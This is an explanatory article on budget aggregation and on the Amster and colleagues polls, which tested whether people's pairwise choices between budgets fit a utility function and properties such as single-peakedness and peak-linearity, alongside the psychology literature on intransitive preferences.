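# Do a person's choices between budgets fit a single utility function?

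## Budget allocations, pairwise choices and the polls that tested them

In budget aggregation, many people each propose how to divide a fixed sum of money, and a rule combines their proposals into one budget. For example, a city that uses participatory budgeting, in which residents decide on part of the public spending, might ask each resident how to split 100 units among schools, welfare and culture. The same mathematics applies to dividing an organisation's funds among its departments, or an event's time among its activities. A budget allocation is any possible division, an issue is an item that receives a share, and a person's ideal budget, or peak, is the allocation she names as best.

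When thousands of residents share a budget, hardly anyone gets their ideal one. Judging whether the result serves them well requires knowing how they evaluate budgets that fall short of their ideal. Nobody has asked them this, so theorists assume an answer, usually a formula. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's judgements follow such a formula, or any regular pattern, by surveying members of an Israeli internet panel.

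### Utility functions and utility models

A utility function assigns a number to every allocation. It fits a person's choices if, in every pair she has judged, the allocation she picked has the higher number. Only the order of the numbers matters, so a function that gives three budgets the values 3, 2 and 1 fits exactly the same choices as one that gives them 900, 5 and −2. For the same reason, Amster and colleagues treat straight-line distance from the ideal budget and the square of that distance as the same account of preferences. A pairwise choice, in which a person sees two allocations together and picks one, shows which she ranks higher but not by how much.

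A utility model is a formula that gives the utility of any allocation once the ideal budget is known, so two residents who both name 40, 30 and 30 as their ideal must rank all other budgets identically. Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* that such models are practical for designers of rules because each citizen has to report only one budget.

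Most of the argument about rules relies on two models of preference. Under ℓ1 ("ell-one") preferences, a person adds up the gaps between actual and ideal funding on each issue and prefers the budget with the smaller total. Under Leontief preferences, which economists know from consumer theory, she finds the issue in each budget that gets the smallest fraction of her ideal funding and prefers the budget where that fraction is larger.

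An example pair from the polls separates the two. A person whose ideal is 40, 30, 30 has to choose between 55, 35, 10 and 20, 15, 65. The gaps add up to 40 for 55, 35, 10 and to 70 for 20, 15, 65, so someone with ℓ1 preferences takes 55, 35, 10. But that budget leaves the last issue with a third of its ideal funding, whereas 20, 15, 65 leaves no issue below half, so someone with Leontief preferences takes 20, 15, 65. (The study's appendix has these two fractions the wrong way round.)

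A person's choices can contradict both formulas and still fit a utility function, since some other assignment of numbers may match everything she chose. That function may also have a general property, such as always rating a budget higher as it moves straight towards her ideal, without following any formula a theorist has written down. There are therefore three different tests: whether her choices fit some utility function, one with a given property, or one named formula. Failing the third is only weak evidence that she would fail the other two.

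### Why the rules depend on the model

The obvious way to combine ideal budgets is to average them. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) traces the formal study of the problem to Intriligator in 1973, who assumed no utility functions and so did not ask whether people would report honestly. Averaging gives them good reason to misreport. Suppose three voters divide 100 between defence and education. Two want 30 for defence and the third wants 60, so the average is 40. If the third voter reports 100 instead, the average rises to about 53, much closer to the 60 she wants.

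Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, worked with three demands on a rule:

- It is truthful if no voter can get a result she likes better by misreporting her ideal budget.
- It is efficient (economists say Pareto optimal) if no other budget would be better for some voter and worse for none.
- It is proportional if, whenever every voter wants the whole sum to go to a single issue, each issue receives a share equal to its share of the voters.

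Proportionality refers only to ideal budgets, but truthfulness and efficiency depend on which budgets voters "like better" among those that are nobody's ideal. The utility model is used to determine these preferences.

With two issues, the possible budgets lie on a line, so the choice of utility model hardly matters. Brandt and colleagues prove that exactly one continuous rule is both truthful and proportional, and that it is also efficient, as long as each voter's utility falls as the budget moves away from her ideal in either direction. The rule takes the median of the voters' figures for one issue and some evenly spaced fixed figures, which for three voters are 0, 33⅓, 66⅔ and 100. A voter whose ideal lies below the median can move it only by reporting a figure above it, which pushes the result further from her ideal.

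With three issues, a budget can differ from a voter's ideal in many ways, and whether the voter prefers it to another budget can depend on the utility formula. In an example adapted from Brandt and colleagues, with ministries in place of abstract issues, Anna wants 80 for defence and 20 for education, while Ben wants 80 for defence and 20 for health. The independent markets mechanism, a rule proposed by Freeman and colleagues, gives 60 to defence and 20 to each of the others. If both voters have ℓ1 preferences, they would prefer 80 for defence and 10 for each of the others, because the total gap from each voter's ideal would fall from 40 to 20, so the mechanism's budget is inefficient. If both have Leontief preferences, which depend on the ministry funded worst relative to the voter's ideal, the same change would make both worse off. Anna's worst-funded ministry is defence under the mechanism's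 budget, with 75% of her ideal, but would be education after the change, with 50%.

Whether voters can gain by misreporting their ideal budgets also depends on the assumed preferences: they can under Leontief preferences but not under ℓ1. If Anna reports 82 for defence and 18 for education, the mechanism yields 62, 18, 20. Her total gap is still 40, so with ℓ1 preferences she gains nothing. With Leontief preferences she gains, because defence rises to 77.5% of her ideal.

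Brandt and colleagues show that, for ℓ1 preferences, no rule is truthful, efficient and proportional when there are at least three issues and at least three voters. Their proof starts from cases in which each voter wants the whole budget spent on a single issue, so proportionality alone determines the result. It then changes one voter's report at a time and reaches a contradiction when Carla wants half the money for defence and half for education, David wants all of it for education, and Eve wants half for education and half for health.

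If Eve reported that she wanted everything for health, then under the three demands the result would have to be one sixth for defence, one half for education and one third for health, a total gap of one third from her real ideal. Under a truthful rule, the gap when she is honest can be no larger. Any shortfall in health counts twice, because it reappears as an excess elsewhere, so health must get at least a third. The same argument applies to Carla. If she reported that she wanted everything for defence, the result would have to be one third, one half and one sixth, also a total gap of one third from her real ideal. When she is honest, health, for which she wants nothing, can therefore get at most a sixth. No budget meets both conditions.

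Any two of the demands are compatible under ℓ1 preferences. The rule that minimises the sum of all voters' gaps is truthful (with suitable tie-breaking) and efficient, but it gives majorities too much. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas, 2022) illustrates this with two projects. If a bare majority wants the whole budget to go to one project and everyone else wants it all to go to the other, the majority's project gets everything.

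Under Leontief preferences, the three demands no longer conflict. Brandt and colleagues show that the Nash product rule, which picks the budget with the largest product of the voters' utilities, meets all of them. For Anna and Ben, the rule gives 66⅔ to defence and 16⅔ to each of the other ministries, so every ministry gets at least five sixths of what each voter wanted. Even groups of voters who coordinate their reports cannot manipulate the rule.

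A city can therefore have all three properties if its residents judge budgets in the Leontief way, but not if they judge by ℓ1. Most theorists have nevertheless worked with ℓ1, according to *Discrete Budget Aggregation*, and *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (2026) continues that work. Brandt and colleagues objected to ℓ1 on intuitive grounds. Someone who would divide conference time among three countries as 10, 40 and 50 should, by ℓ1, be fairly content with 0, 45 and 55, although one country then gets no time. Such intuitions cannot show how citizens actually choose. Erel Segal-Halevi, a computer scientist and one of Brandt's three co-authors, also co-authored the polls.

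### How the polls worked

Amster and colleagues built an open-source web system and recruited participants through a commercial panel company, which pays its members in points that they can exchange for money. Each poll opens with a scenario in which the participant divides 100 among three, four or five issues. These are ministries, such as defence, education and health, in the national version, and local issues, such as educational institutions, support for people in need and cultural events, in the municipal version. The participant enters her ideal budget, which must sum to 100 and give something to at least two issues. On the screens that require multiples of 5, a button rescales entries that do not comply, for example turning 91, 4 and 1 into 90, 5 and 5.

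The system then reminds her of her ideal budget, explains that real budgets differ from it, and shows her pairs of other allocations, usually 10 to 12 pairs. She picks the better allocation in each pair. An algorithm computes the pairs from her ideal budget, because every hypothesis being tested is about how people judge departures from their own ideal. The polls differ mainly in this algorithm. To compare two utility models, it looks for pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. To test a general property, it builds pairs for which the property predicts the answer or requires two answers to agree. A few polls use a different format. In one, participants rank three allocations at a time, and in others they choose between budgets for two consecutive years.

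Participants cannot answer that two budgets are equally good, so someone who sees no difference must still pick one, and her pick looks the same as a firm preference. The ideal budgets they enter are also somewhat imprecise where the system accepts only multiples of 5. A person whose ideal is 42, 33 and 25 has to enter something else, and the algorithm treats her entry as exact. In the three-issue polls, the most common entries were 40, 30, 30 (445 times) and 50, 25, 25 (284 times). With four issues, the most common entry was an equal split.

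Two attention checks guard against careless answers. One offers the participant's own ideal budget as an option, so choosing the other option contradicts what she has just entered. About 45% of those who failed the checks failed this question, even though their ideal budget appeared directly above it. Participants who fail receive a reduced payment, and the researchers bar them from later polls and exclude their answers from the results. These penalties give people a reason to read carefully but not to answer sincerely, as Amster and colleagues acknowledge. Because questions of opinion have no correct answer to reward, the researchers rely, as pollsters generally do, on people wanting to express their views.

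### Versions and sample

Amster and colleagues posted the study in October 2025 under the title *What Are People's Actual Utility Functions in Budget Aggregation?* That version covered 623 people, of whom 461 passed the attention checks. During 2026 they expanded the study, changed its title, and moved the main comparison of utility models from three issues to four. The revised version covers 67 polls and 5,162 observations, of which 3,239 remain after the checks. Each observation is one person's participation in one poll, and some people took several polls, so there are fewer individuals than observations.

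| Issues in the poll | Observations | Failed the checks | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,845 | 886 (31.1%) | 1,959 |
| 4 | 1,592 | 691 (43.4%) | 901 |
| 5 | 725 | 346 (47.7%) | 379 |
| All | 5,162 | 1,923 (37.3%) | 3,239 |

Amster and colleagues attribute the rising failure rate to the effort of comparing longer lists of numbers. The percentages they report therefore describe only people who managed the task, and these were a smaller share of participants with five issues than with three.

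The polls had many participants in total, but each hypothesis was tested in its own poll, and each poll was small. The three-issue comparisons of models had about 30 participants each, and most of the four-issue ones had between 60 and 68. With 60 people, a share near one half has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points, so small differences between polls mean little. All the participants came from one country, and Amster and colleagues do not claim that the results hold elsewhere. They suggest that a city considering a rule run the polls on its own residents.

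## When pairwise choices fit some utility function

The least demanding of the three tests is whether any utility function, meaning any assignment of numbers to budgets, however irregular, matches every choice a person made. For a finite list of choices, one does if and only if the choices contain no cycle. A cycle is a chain of choices that returns to its start, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. It can include more than three budgets, or only two if a person sees the same pair twice and answers differently.

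### Why only a cycle rules out a utility function

If a utility function u fitted the cycle of A, B and C, then u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), and u(A) would be larger than itself. So no utility function fits choices that contain a cycle.

If the choices contain no cycle, we can number the budgets so that each budget the person picked has a higher number than the one they rejected. We start from any budget in the list. If the person picked another budget over it, we move to that one, and continue in the same way. We never return to an earlier budget, because that would complete a cycle. Since the list is finite, we eventually reach a budget that the person never rejected for another. We give this budget the highest number and remove it from the list. The remaining choices still contain no cycle, so we can repeat the process, assigning the next-highest number each time, until every budget has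 one. If the person picked A over B, we could not have removed B while A was still on the list, so A has the higher number.

The theorem guarantees very little about the utility function, which can assign any values to budgets she never judged and very different values to two budgets that differ by a single unit. It also doesn't establish whether someone whose choices contain a cycle is irrational.

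The proof assumes that every choice is a strict preference. If picking A over B meant only that A is at least as good as B, a function that gives all budgets the same number would fit any set of answers, including cycles. The polls forced a pick in every pair, so the analysis has to treat each pick as strict.

### Pairs that cannot produce a cycle

If a participant judges ten pairs made up of twenty different budgets, a utility function that assigns 1 to each budget she picked and 0 to each she rejected will fit her choices. A function built the same way would fit any of the 1,024 possible sets of answers, so choices from pairs that share no budget can never rule out every utility function.

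Pairwise choices can rule out utility functions with a particular property, even when some other utility function fits. Amster and colleagues tested whether utility is star-shaped, meaning that it rises along every straight line towards the ideal budget. For each pair, they drew a new random budget and asked the participant to choose between it and a mixture of it and her ideal budget. Someone who always picks the random budget fails the test completely, but her choices still fit a utility function that assigns one to each budget she picked and zero to each budget she rejected.

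Economists face the same limit when they study purchases. Purchases can fail to fit a utility function because two choices directly contradict each other or because three or more form a cycle, and only the longer cycle tests transitivity separately. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, in *Transitivity of preferences: When does it matter?*, worked out which prices and incomes allow a longer cycle without a direct contradiction. Under any others, checking for transitivity adds nothing beyond comparing choices two at a time. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) notes that with only two goods it never adds anything, however many choices a person makes.

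### A cycle from the polls

One participant in the budget polls made these three choices:

| Options | Choice |
|---|---|
| 42, 32, 26 or 25, 50, 25 | 25, 50, 25 |
| 42, 32, 26 or 25, 32, 43 | 42, 32, 26 |
| 25, 50, 25 or 25, 32, 43 | 25, 32, 43 |

A utility function that fits these choices would have to rate (25, 50, 25) above (42, 32, 26), (42, 32, 26) above (25, 32, 43), and (25, 32, 43) above (25, 50, 25). No function can do this, whatever weights it puts on the issues.

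Apart from rounding, all three budgets give the issues the same base of 25, 32 and 25, and each adds the remaining 18 or so to a different issue. So the participant was in effect choosing which issue should get the remainder. She preferred giving it to the second issue over the first, the first over the third, and the third over the second.

The poll's method of building budgets suggests that her ideal is (30, 40, 30). The total gap from that ideal is 20 for (25, 50, 25), 24 for (42, 32, 26), and 26 for (25, 32, 43). Someone with ℓ1 preferences would therefore have made the same choices as she did in the first two rows and the opposite choice in the third. The third answer may be a slip, but reversing either of the others would also remove the cycle, and the three answers don't show which one she would take back.

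### Measuring how far choices are from an order

A single cycle in a person's choices rules out a utility function, but a person with one cycle among a hundred answers is more consistent than a person with dozens. The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith measured this consistency by counting circular triads, which are sets of three options whose pairwise choices form a cycle.

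The count needs only the number of comparisons each option won, provided the person has judged every pair. In a triad without a cycle, exactly one option beats both of the others. An option with w wins is in that position in w(w − 1)/2 triads. With n options there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triads altogether, so

circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all options.

For example, suppose five budgets win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. Of the ten triads, 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 have a clear winner, so the other three are circular. Five budgets allow at most five circular triads, and a person who tosses a coin for every pair would average 2.5.

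If a person has judged every pair, counting circular triads is enough to detect longer cycles, because the budgets in any longer cycle include a circular triad. In a cycle of four or more budgets, she picked some budget A over B, and B over C. If she also picked C over A, these three form a circular triad. If she picked A over C, dropping B leaves a shorter cycle, and repeating this step eventually produces a circular triad.

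Another measure is the smallest number of choices whose reversal would remove every cycle. It works even when a person has judged only some of the pairs. Dropping choices instead of reversing them gives the same number. Once the fewest possible choices have been dropped, some order fits the rest. Each dropped choice must contradict that order, since otherwise it could have stayed, so reversing it makes it agree.

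The two measures can differ greatly. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine someone who ranks objects numbered 0 to 101 and always prefers the higher number, with one exception. If she prefers 0 to 2, her choices contain one circular triad. If she instead prefers 0 to 101, they contain 100, because every object in between completes a cycle. In both cases, reversing that one choice restores a perfect order.

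### The direct test in the budget polls

Amster and colleagues checked for cycles in a poll whose main purpose was to test peak-linearity, the property that a ranking of budgets stays the same when all of them move the same fraction of the way to the ideal. Each participant judged all three pairs in each of four groups of three budgets, twelve pairs in total, so a cycle could appear in any group. One group was the extreme budgets 80, 10, 10; 10, 80, 10; and 10, 10, 80. The other three groups mixed these budgets with the participant's ideal, each in a different proportion.

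Of 76 participants, 69 (90.8%) had no cycle in any group, with a 95% confidence interval from 81% to 95%. (An appendix table lists 77 participants.) By the theorem, for each of these 69 people, some utility function fits all twelve answers. In the national version, 39 people had no cycles, five had a cycle in one group and one had cycles in two. In that version 96.0% of groups had no cycle, compared with 98.3% in the municipal version.

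As a baseline, about 24 of the 76 would have passed if everyone had answered by coin toss. Three pairs have eight possible sets of answers, and two of these are cycles, one in each direction, so coin tosses avoid a cycle in a given group with probability 3/4. The chance of avoiding one in all four groups is (3/4)⁴, or about 32%.

The result is far above chance, but the test is lenient. Suppose a person ranks A above B and B above C, and answers each question wrongly with probability e. If her only mistake is about A and B, her answers still form an order, with those two swapped. Her answers form a cycle only if she is wrong about A and C alone, or right about A and C but wrong about both other pairs. The probability of a cycle is therefore e(1 − e). Someone who errs on one answer in ten would still pass all four groups about 69% of the time. If all participants had firm rankings and erred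 equally often, a pass rate of 91% would imply an error in roughly one answer in forty.

The budgets also made it easy to be consistent. Within each group, they differed only in which issue received the extra money, as in the cycle above. A participant who ranked defence, education and health, and always chose the budget that favoured the higher-ranked issue, would be consistent without weighing any amounts. Three budgets that each traded off all the issues in different ways would be harder to rank.

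The poll also left most possible cycles untested. Twelve budgets form 66 pairs and 220 triads, but each participant judged only 12 pairs, which cover four triads. No question compared budgets from different groups, so a cycle across groups could not appear. A few questions comparing budgets across groups would have made the test of utility much stronger. The polls in which participants ranked three budgets at once could not reveal cycles, because a ranking cannot contain one.

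### What experiments on transitivity add

Psychologists have looked for cycles in experiments designed to produce them. In the best-known attempt, *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) reported "consistent and predictable intransitivities" under specified experimental conditions. He used five gambles in which the prize fell as the chance of winning rose. The gambles in a later replication ranged from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40, at 2007 prices.

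Neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24 in the chance of winning, which is hard to see on the wheels that displayed the odds. A person may therefore ignore the odds and choose the bigger prize in each of these pairs. But the difference in odds is obvious between the two ends of the series, $28.00 and $22.40, so she may choose the likelier $22.40 there, and her choices then form a cycle. Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept the eight who seemed most prone to this pattern, and had each of them judge all ten pairs 20 times.

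People often change their answer when they see the same pair of gambles again, so Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it in most trials. He then tested weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also picks A over C at least half the time.

Regenwetter and colleagues object that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if the person has a consistent order in mind at every moment. Their example is a professor who always chooses the meeting place nearest to where she is teaching that day. She teaches equally often in three buildings. From nearest to farthest, the meeting places rank ABC from the first building, BCA from the second and CAB from the third. She therefore picks A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

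Pooling different people's answers can have the same effect. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) reanalysed choices that 31 people made between pairs of 17 snacks. The pooled choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, but this may be because some people in the sample liked chocolate and others liked fruit flavours. Similarly, a cycle in majority votes would not be evidence that any one citizen's choices form a cycle. Amster and colleagues avoided this problem by checking each participant separately.

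To allow for changing preferences, Regenwetter and colleagues tested a mixture model. It assumes that a person has a strict order in mind whenever she answers, but that the order can vary from one answer to the next. The model still limits how often she can make each choice. Whenever her current order has A above B and B above C, it also has A above C. If she picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, both must hold in at least 80% of cases, so she has to pick A over C at least 80% of the time. In general, with P for the probability of a choice,

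P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

For up to five options, a set of choice probabilities fits the model if and only if it satisfies this inequality for every three options. In Tversky's data, six of the eight participants broke at least one of the inequalities, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student judged three sets of five gambles, again with 20 repetitions per pair, which gave 54 data sets. Two of these violated the model significantly, and both came from the same student. Four of 107 pooled data sets from earlier research also violated it significantly. Chance alone would produce about this many violations at the 5% level. The test was reasonably sensitive. In simulations of 1,000 alternatives that violated the model, it rejected the model 76.6% of the time.

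This is good evidence against a fixed cyclic preference in most people, but it does little to show that they have a single utility function. Choosing by coin toss would also satisfy every inequality, since ½ + ½ − ½ is less than 1. One student's answers to a set of gambles with equal expected value contained 55 circular triads over 20 rounds, when coin tossing would give 50 on average. These answers still fitted the mixture model well. The student may have been following a different utility function at each moment, but no single function fits all the answers.

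The distinction affects how to read the budget polls, where most questions appeared only once. A person like the professor, whose order changed afresh among ABC, BCA and CAB with every question, would give cyclic answers to the three pairs one third of the time, more often than someone who answered by tossing a coin. In the polls, 91% of participants produced no cycle, which suggests that few of them were changing their order in this way, at least within one sitting and about which issue deserved more money.

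Psychologists still disagree about Tversky's cycles. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasted the mixture model with an approach in which a person keeps the same preferences through a block of questions but sometimes answers by mistake. Asking each question twice in a block lets researchers estimate how often she errs and check whether any cycles remain. *Risky Decision Making* (2016) reports that several attempts to replicate Tversky's experiment did not find his pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, reviewed six replications and came to a different view. They fitted a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time, and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way the model predicts.

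Researchers disagree partly about the standard of proof. Majority choices that form a cycle violate weak stochastic transitivity, but they can still fit a mixture of orders. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) examine how to tell genuine cycles from noise. Choice frequencies alone may not settle this, so some economists have turned to other evidence, such as how long people take to decide.

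Forcing people to choose can also produce cycles. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people choose more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to maximising a utility function, and most were indifferent between some of the goods, typically in more than three cases. In the budget polls, they would have had to break those ties. Someone who finds three budgets equally good and picks at random from each pair produces a cycle a quarter of the time, although a utility function that allows ties describes her choices perfectly. Amster and colleagues didn't let participants express indifference because they wanted to stop them from lazily calling all non-ideal budgets equally bad. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend allowing it in tests of transitivity. Some of the seven people with cycles may have had no preference between the budgets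 in those cycles.

Recent studies of purchases also find that longer cycles are uncommon. People in these studies choose among the combinations they can afford as prices change, and economists check their choices for cycles using a condition called GARP. In *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), 134 of 154 subjects directly contradicted themselves in at least one pair of choices, but only 25 had a longer cycle that did not reduce to such a contradiction. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* found an average rate of 7.7% for violations due to transitivity. People in these experiments depart from a utility function mostly by reversing themselves between two choices. The budget polls were unlikely to detect such reversals because they did not systematically repeat the same pair.

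### Citizens' choices about public finance

These experiments all concern gambles, snacks or purchases. Hansen's *Individuals, Institutions, and Public Preferences over Public Finance* (1998) is closer in subject to the budget polls. Hansen designed survey questions to test whether individual Americans' preferences about taxes, deficits and public spending were complete, consistent and coherent. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, included a set of these questions in its 1995 pilot. Hansen found public opinion "remarkably well structured".

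His finding, from a different country and three decades earlier, supports the polls, although his respondents were judging the overall size of taxes, spending and borrowing, not the division of a fixed sum among ministries. He also found that they overwhelmingly favoured keeping policy as it was, which makes consistency easier. If a person prefers the current budget to every proposed change, her choices cannot form a cycle that includes it, because she never chooses another budget over it. But we then learn little from her answers about how she would rank the changes against one another. The Israeli participants had to make that kind of comparison when the poll left out their ideal budget.

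## Which general properties people's budget preferences have

Designers of rules have to assume something about the utility function that fits people's choices, not just that one exists. They usually assume a formula, such as ℓ1, that combines several general properties: utility rises as a budget approaches the ideal, all issues count equally, and a surplus is as bad as a shortfall of the same size. Testing each property separately can show which ones people's choices contradict.

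### Moving towards the ideal budget

Write p for the ideal budget, q for any other budget and λ for a fraction between 0 and 1. The mixture λp + (1 − λ)q lies the fraction λ of the way from q to p. If utility is star-shaped, rising along every straight line towards the ideal, then

u(p) > u(λp + (1 − λ)q) > u(q).

For example, a person whose ideal budget is (30, 40, 30) must prefer (40, 35, 25) to (50, 30, 20), because (40, 35, 25) is halfway between (50, 30, 20) and her ideal.

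Amster and colleagues asked each participant ten questions of this kind, with mixtures between a tenth and nine tenths of the way to the ideal. Of 84 participants, 40 chose the mixture every time and another 23 chose it nine times. So 63 participants (75%, 95% confidence interval 65% to 83%) agreed with the property on at least nine of the ten questions. If participants had chosen at random, about 1% would be expected to do so.

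The researchers suspected that awkward figures such as 27.5 might put people off, so they ran the poll both with exact mixtures and with figures rounded to multiples of 5. The results hardly differed, but rounding can leave a participant choosing between two identical budgets. If the ideal is 30, 40, 30 and the random budget is 20, 60, 20, the mixture a tenth of the way from the random budget to the ideal is 21, 58, 21, which rounds back to 20, 60, 20.

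This probably explains why agreement was only 77% for mixtures a tenth of the way to the ideal, compared with 85% to 93% for the other mixtures. If the random budgets are multiples of 5 and the ideal gives every issue at least 25, the two budgets are identical in at least a quarter of the pairs at this distance. If they were identical in a third of the pairs and people chose at random there, 90% agreement on the rest would give 77% overall. The poll therefore slightly understates how many people prefer to move towards their ideal.

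Multi-dimensional single-peakedness is a stronger property. It requires a person to prefer one budget to another whenever the first is at least as close to her ideal on every issue, strictly closer on at least one, and never on the opposite side of the ideal from the second. This holds even if the first budget is not on the straight line between the second and her ideal. For example, if her ideal is 40, 30, 30, she must prefer 10, 50, 40 to 5, 55, 40, because changing 5, 55, 40 to 10, 50, 40 moves five units from an issue with too much to an issue with too little.

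| Issues | Agreed on at least 90% of questions | Share | Closer budget chosen, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79 of 87 | 91% | 94.4% |
| 4 | 22 of 30 | 73% | 90.3% |
| 5 | 26 of 33 | 79% | 89.7% |

The samples with four and five issues are too small to compare with each other. In all three, people chose the closer budget about nine times out of ten or more.

Multi-dimensional single-peakedness implies star-shapedness. When a budget moves straight towards a person's ideal, every issue that was off target moves closer to its ideal level without overshooting, so a person with single-peaked preferences must prefer the result. Yet with three issues, more people passed the test of single-peakedness (91%) than the test of star-shapedness (75%).

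This is because the polls used different pairs of budgets. To test single-peakedness, the algorithm took money from the most overfunded issue and gave it to the most underfunded one. With three issues, one amount usually stayed the same, so the participant only had to decide whether a single transfer was an improvement. The algorithm also discarded pairs that rounding had made identical. In the star-shapedness poll, all three amounts could change at once, and the identical pairs remained.

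A person passes either test by making at most one contrary choice on ten particular pairs, so passing doesn't show that the property holds on all pairs. Apart from rounding effects, single-peakedness also determines the answer to every question in the star-shapedness poll, so failing that poll is evidence against both properties. The 91% is best read as a success rate on fairly easy pairs, and is too high an estimate of how many people would satisfy single-peakedness on harder ones.

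Neither property determines which budget a person prefers when one is closer to their ideal on defence and the other is closer on education. Most political disagreements about budgets involve choices like this, and the remaining properties concern them.

### Keeping the same ranking at every distance

A person's preferences are peak-linear if moving any two budgets the same fraction of the way to her ideal never changes which one she prefers. Suppose her ideal is 30, 20, 50 and she prefers 10, 10, 80 to 10, 80, 10. Moving both budgets halfway to her ideal gives 20, 15, 65 and 20, 50, 30. If her preferences are peak-linear, she prefers 20, 15, 65.

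Brandt and colleagues define the property in terms of amounts of utility: moving a budget the fraction λ of the way to the ideal yields the fraction λ of the possible gain, so

u(λp + (1 − λ)q) = λu(p) + (1 − λ)u(q).

Pairwise choices cannot reveal amounts, so Amster and colleagues tested only what the definition implies for rankings.

Peak-linearity would make preferences much simpler to describe. Every budget other than the ideal lies on a line from the ideal to a budget at the edge, meaning one that gives at least one issue nothing. So if we knew a peak-linear person's ideal and her utility for the budgets at the edge, we could work out her utility for all the others.

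Peak-linearity implies star-shapedness if utility is continuous, meaning that it never jumps when a budget changes slightly. Suppose that moving some budget q halfway to the ideal did not improve it. By peak-linearity, two budgets keep their ranking when both move halfway to the ideal, so no later half-step would be an improvement either. These steps bring the budget as close to the ideal as we like, so by continuity the ideal would be no better than q, which is a contradiction. The implication can fail without continuity, because a person who assigns utility 1 to her ideal and 0 to every other budget has peak-linear preferences but gains nothing when a budget moves closer to the ideal without reaching it.

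Neither peak-linearity nor multi-dimensional single-peakedness implies the other. Amster and colleagues prove that Leontief preferences are peak-linear. But a person with Leontief preferences and an ideal of 40, 30, 30 is indifferent between 20, 25, 55 and 20, 30, 50, because the issue funded least relative to its ideal gets half its ideal in both. Single-peakedness would require her to prefer 20, 30, 50.

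For the opposite case, they use the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ that rises steeply as an issue's share approaches zero. Preferences based on it are single-peaked but not peak-linear. Someone whose ideal is 80, 20 and who judges by the KL divergence prefers 50, 50 to 97, 3, which leaves the second issue almost unfunded. If both budgets move nine tenths of the way to her ideal, they become 77, 23 and 81.7, 18.3. Neither issue is now close to zero in either budget, and she prefers the one that came from 97, 3. So a person can violate peak-linearity for a good reason, such as a special dislike of leaving anything almost unfunded.

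In the poll where 91% of participants had no cycles, participants compared three extreme budgets, then compared the same three after each was moved a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way to their ideal budget. Their answers matched those about the extreme budgets 85% of the time at a quarter of the way, 83% at a half and 74% at three quarters. (The study's formula gives these distances in reverse, but its worked example shows which budgets participants saw.) Agreement may be lowest near the ideal because the budgets there are harder to tell apart. The extreme budgets differ by 70 on two issues, but only by 17.5 after moving three quarters of the way.

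About a third of the 76 participants kept a single ranking at every distance. The study counts 24 such people on one measure and 26 on another, although the two counts should agree. It also reports 46 people with at least 90% agreement, but the 90% label must be wrong. There were nine answers to match, and eight out of nine is 89%, so only people who matched all nine could reach 90%.

If people answered by tossing coins, about one in 500 would keep a single ranking throughout, so a third is high. But it is lower than we would expect if everyone had peak-linear preferences and made only occasional mistakes. The small number of cycles implied an error rate of about one answer in forty, and at that rate about three quarters of people with peak-linear preferences would have answered all twelve questions without a mistake. Many participants probably did change their ranking as the budgets approached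 their ideal, in an orderly enough way to leave no cycle at any one distance. Since ℓ1, straight-line distance and Leontief preferences are all peak-linear, none of them fits someone whose ranking really changes in this way.

The participants who kept one ranking may not have compared distances. In this poll, a participant could avoid cycles and pass the test of peak-linearity just by following a fixed order of priority among the ministries.

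### Treating issues and directions alike

ℓ1 and straight-line distance (ℓ2) belong to a family called the ℓp distances, which depend only on the sizes of the gaps between a budget and the ideal. It makes no difference which issue has a gap, a property called issue symmetry, or whether the gap is a surplus or a shortfall, which is sign symmetry.

Brandt and colleagues show how odd this can be with the example of a citizen who thinks that two large districts should get 40 each and two small ones 10 each. Under any ℓp distance, she is indifferent between (50, 30, 10, 10) and (40, 40, 20, 0), because each budget differs from her ideal by 10 in two districts and matches it in the other two. But the second budget leaves one district with no money.

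To test issue symmetry, Amster and colleagues took a pair of random budgets and rotated the gaps among the issues. For an ideal of 30, 30, 40, one group of questions was:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 50, 34, 16 | 20, 25, 55 |
| Gaps moved by one issue | 6, 50, 44 | 45, 20, 35 |
| Gaps moved by two issues | 34, 6, 60 | 25, 45, 30 |

A person with issue-symmetric preferences chooses A in all three rows or B in all three. Only 8 of 73 participants did so in all four of their groups. On average, people gave matching answers in about half the groups, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce matches in a quarter of them. A person who cares about some issues more than others can also give matching answers, so the share of matching groups doesn't measure how symmetric people's preferences are. In the example, the gaps add up to 48 for A and 30 for B in every row,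 so such a person could choose B every time because it is much closer to her ideal.

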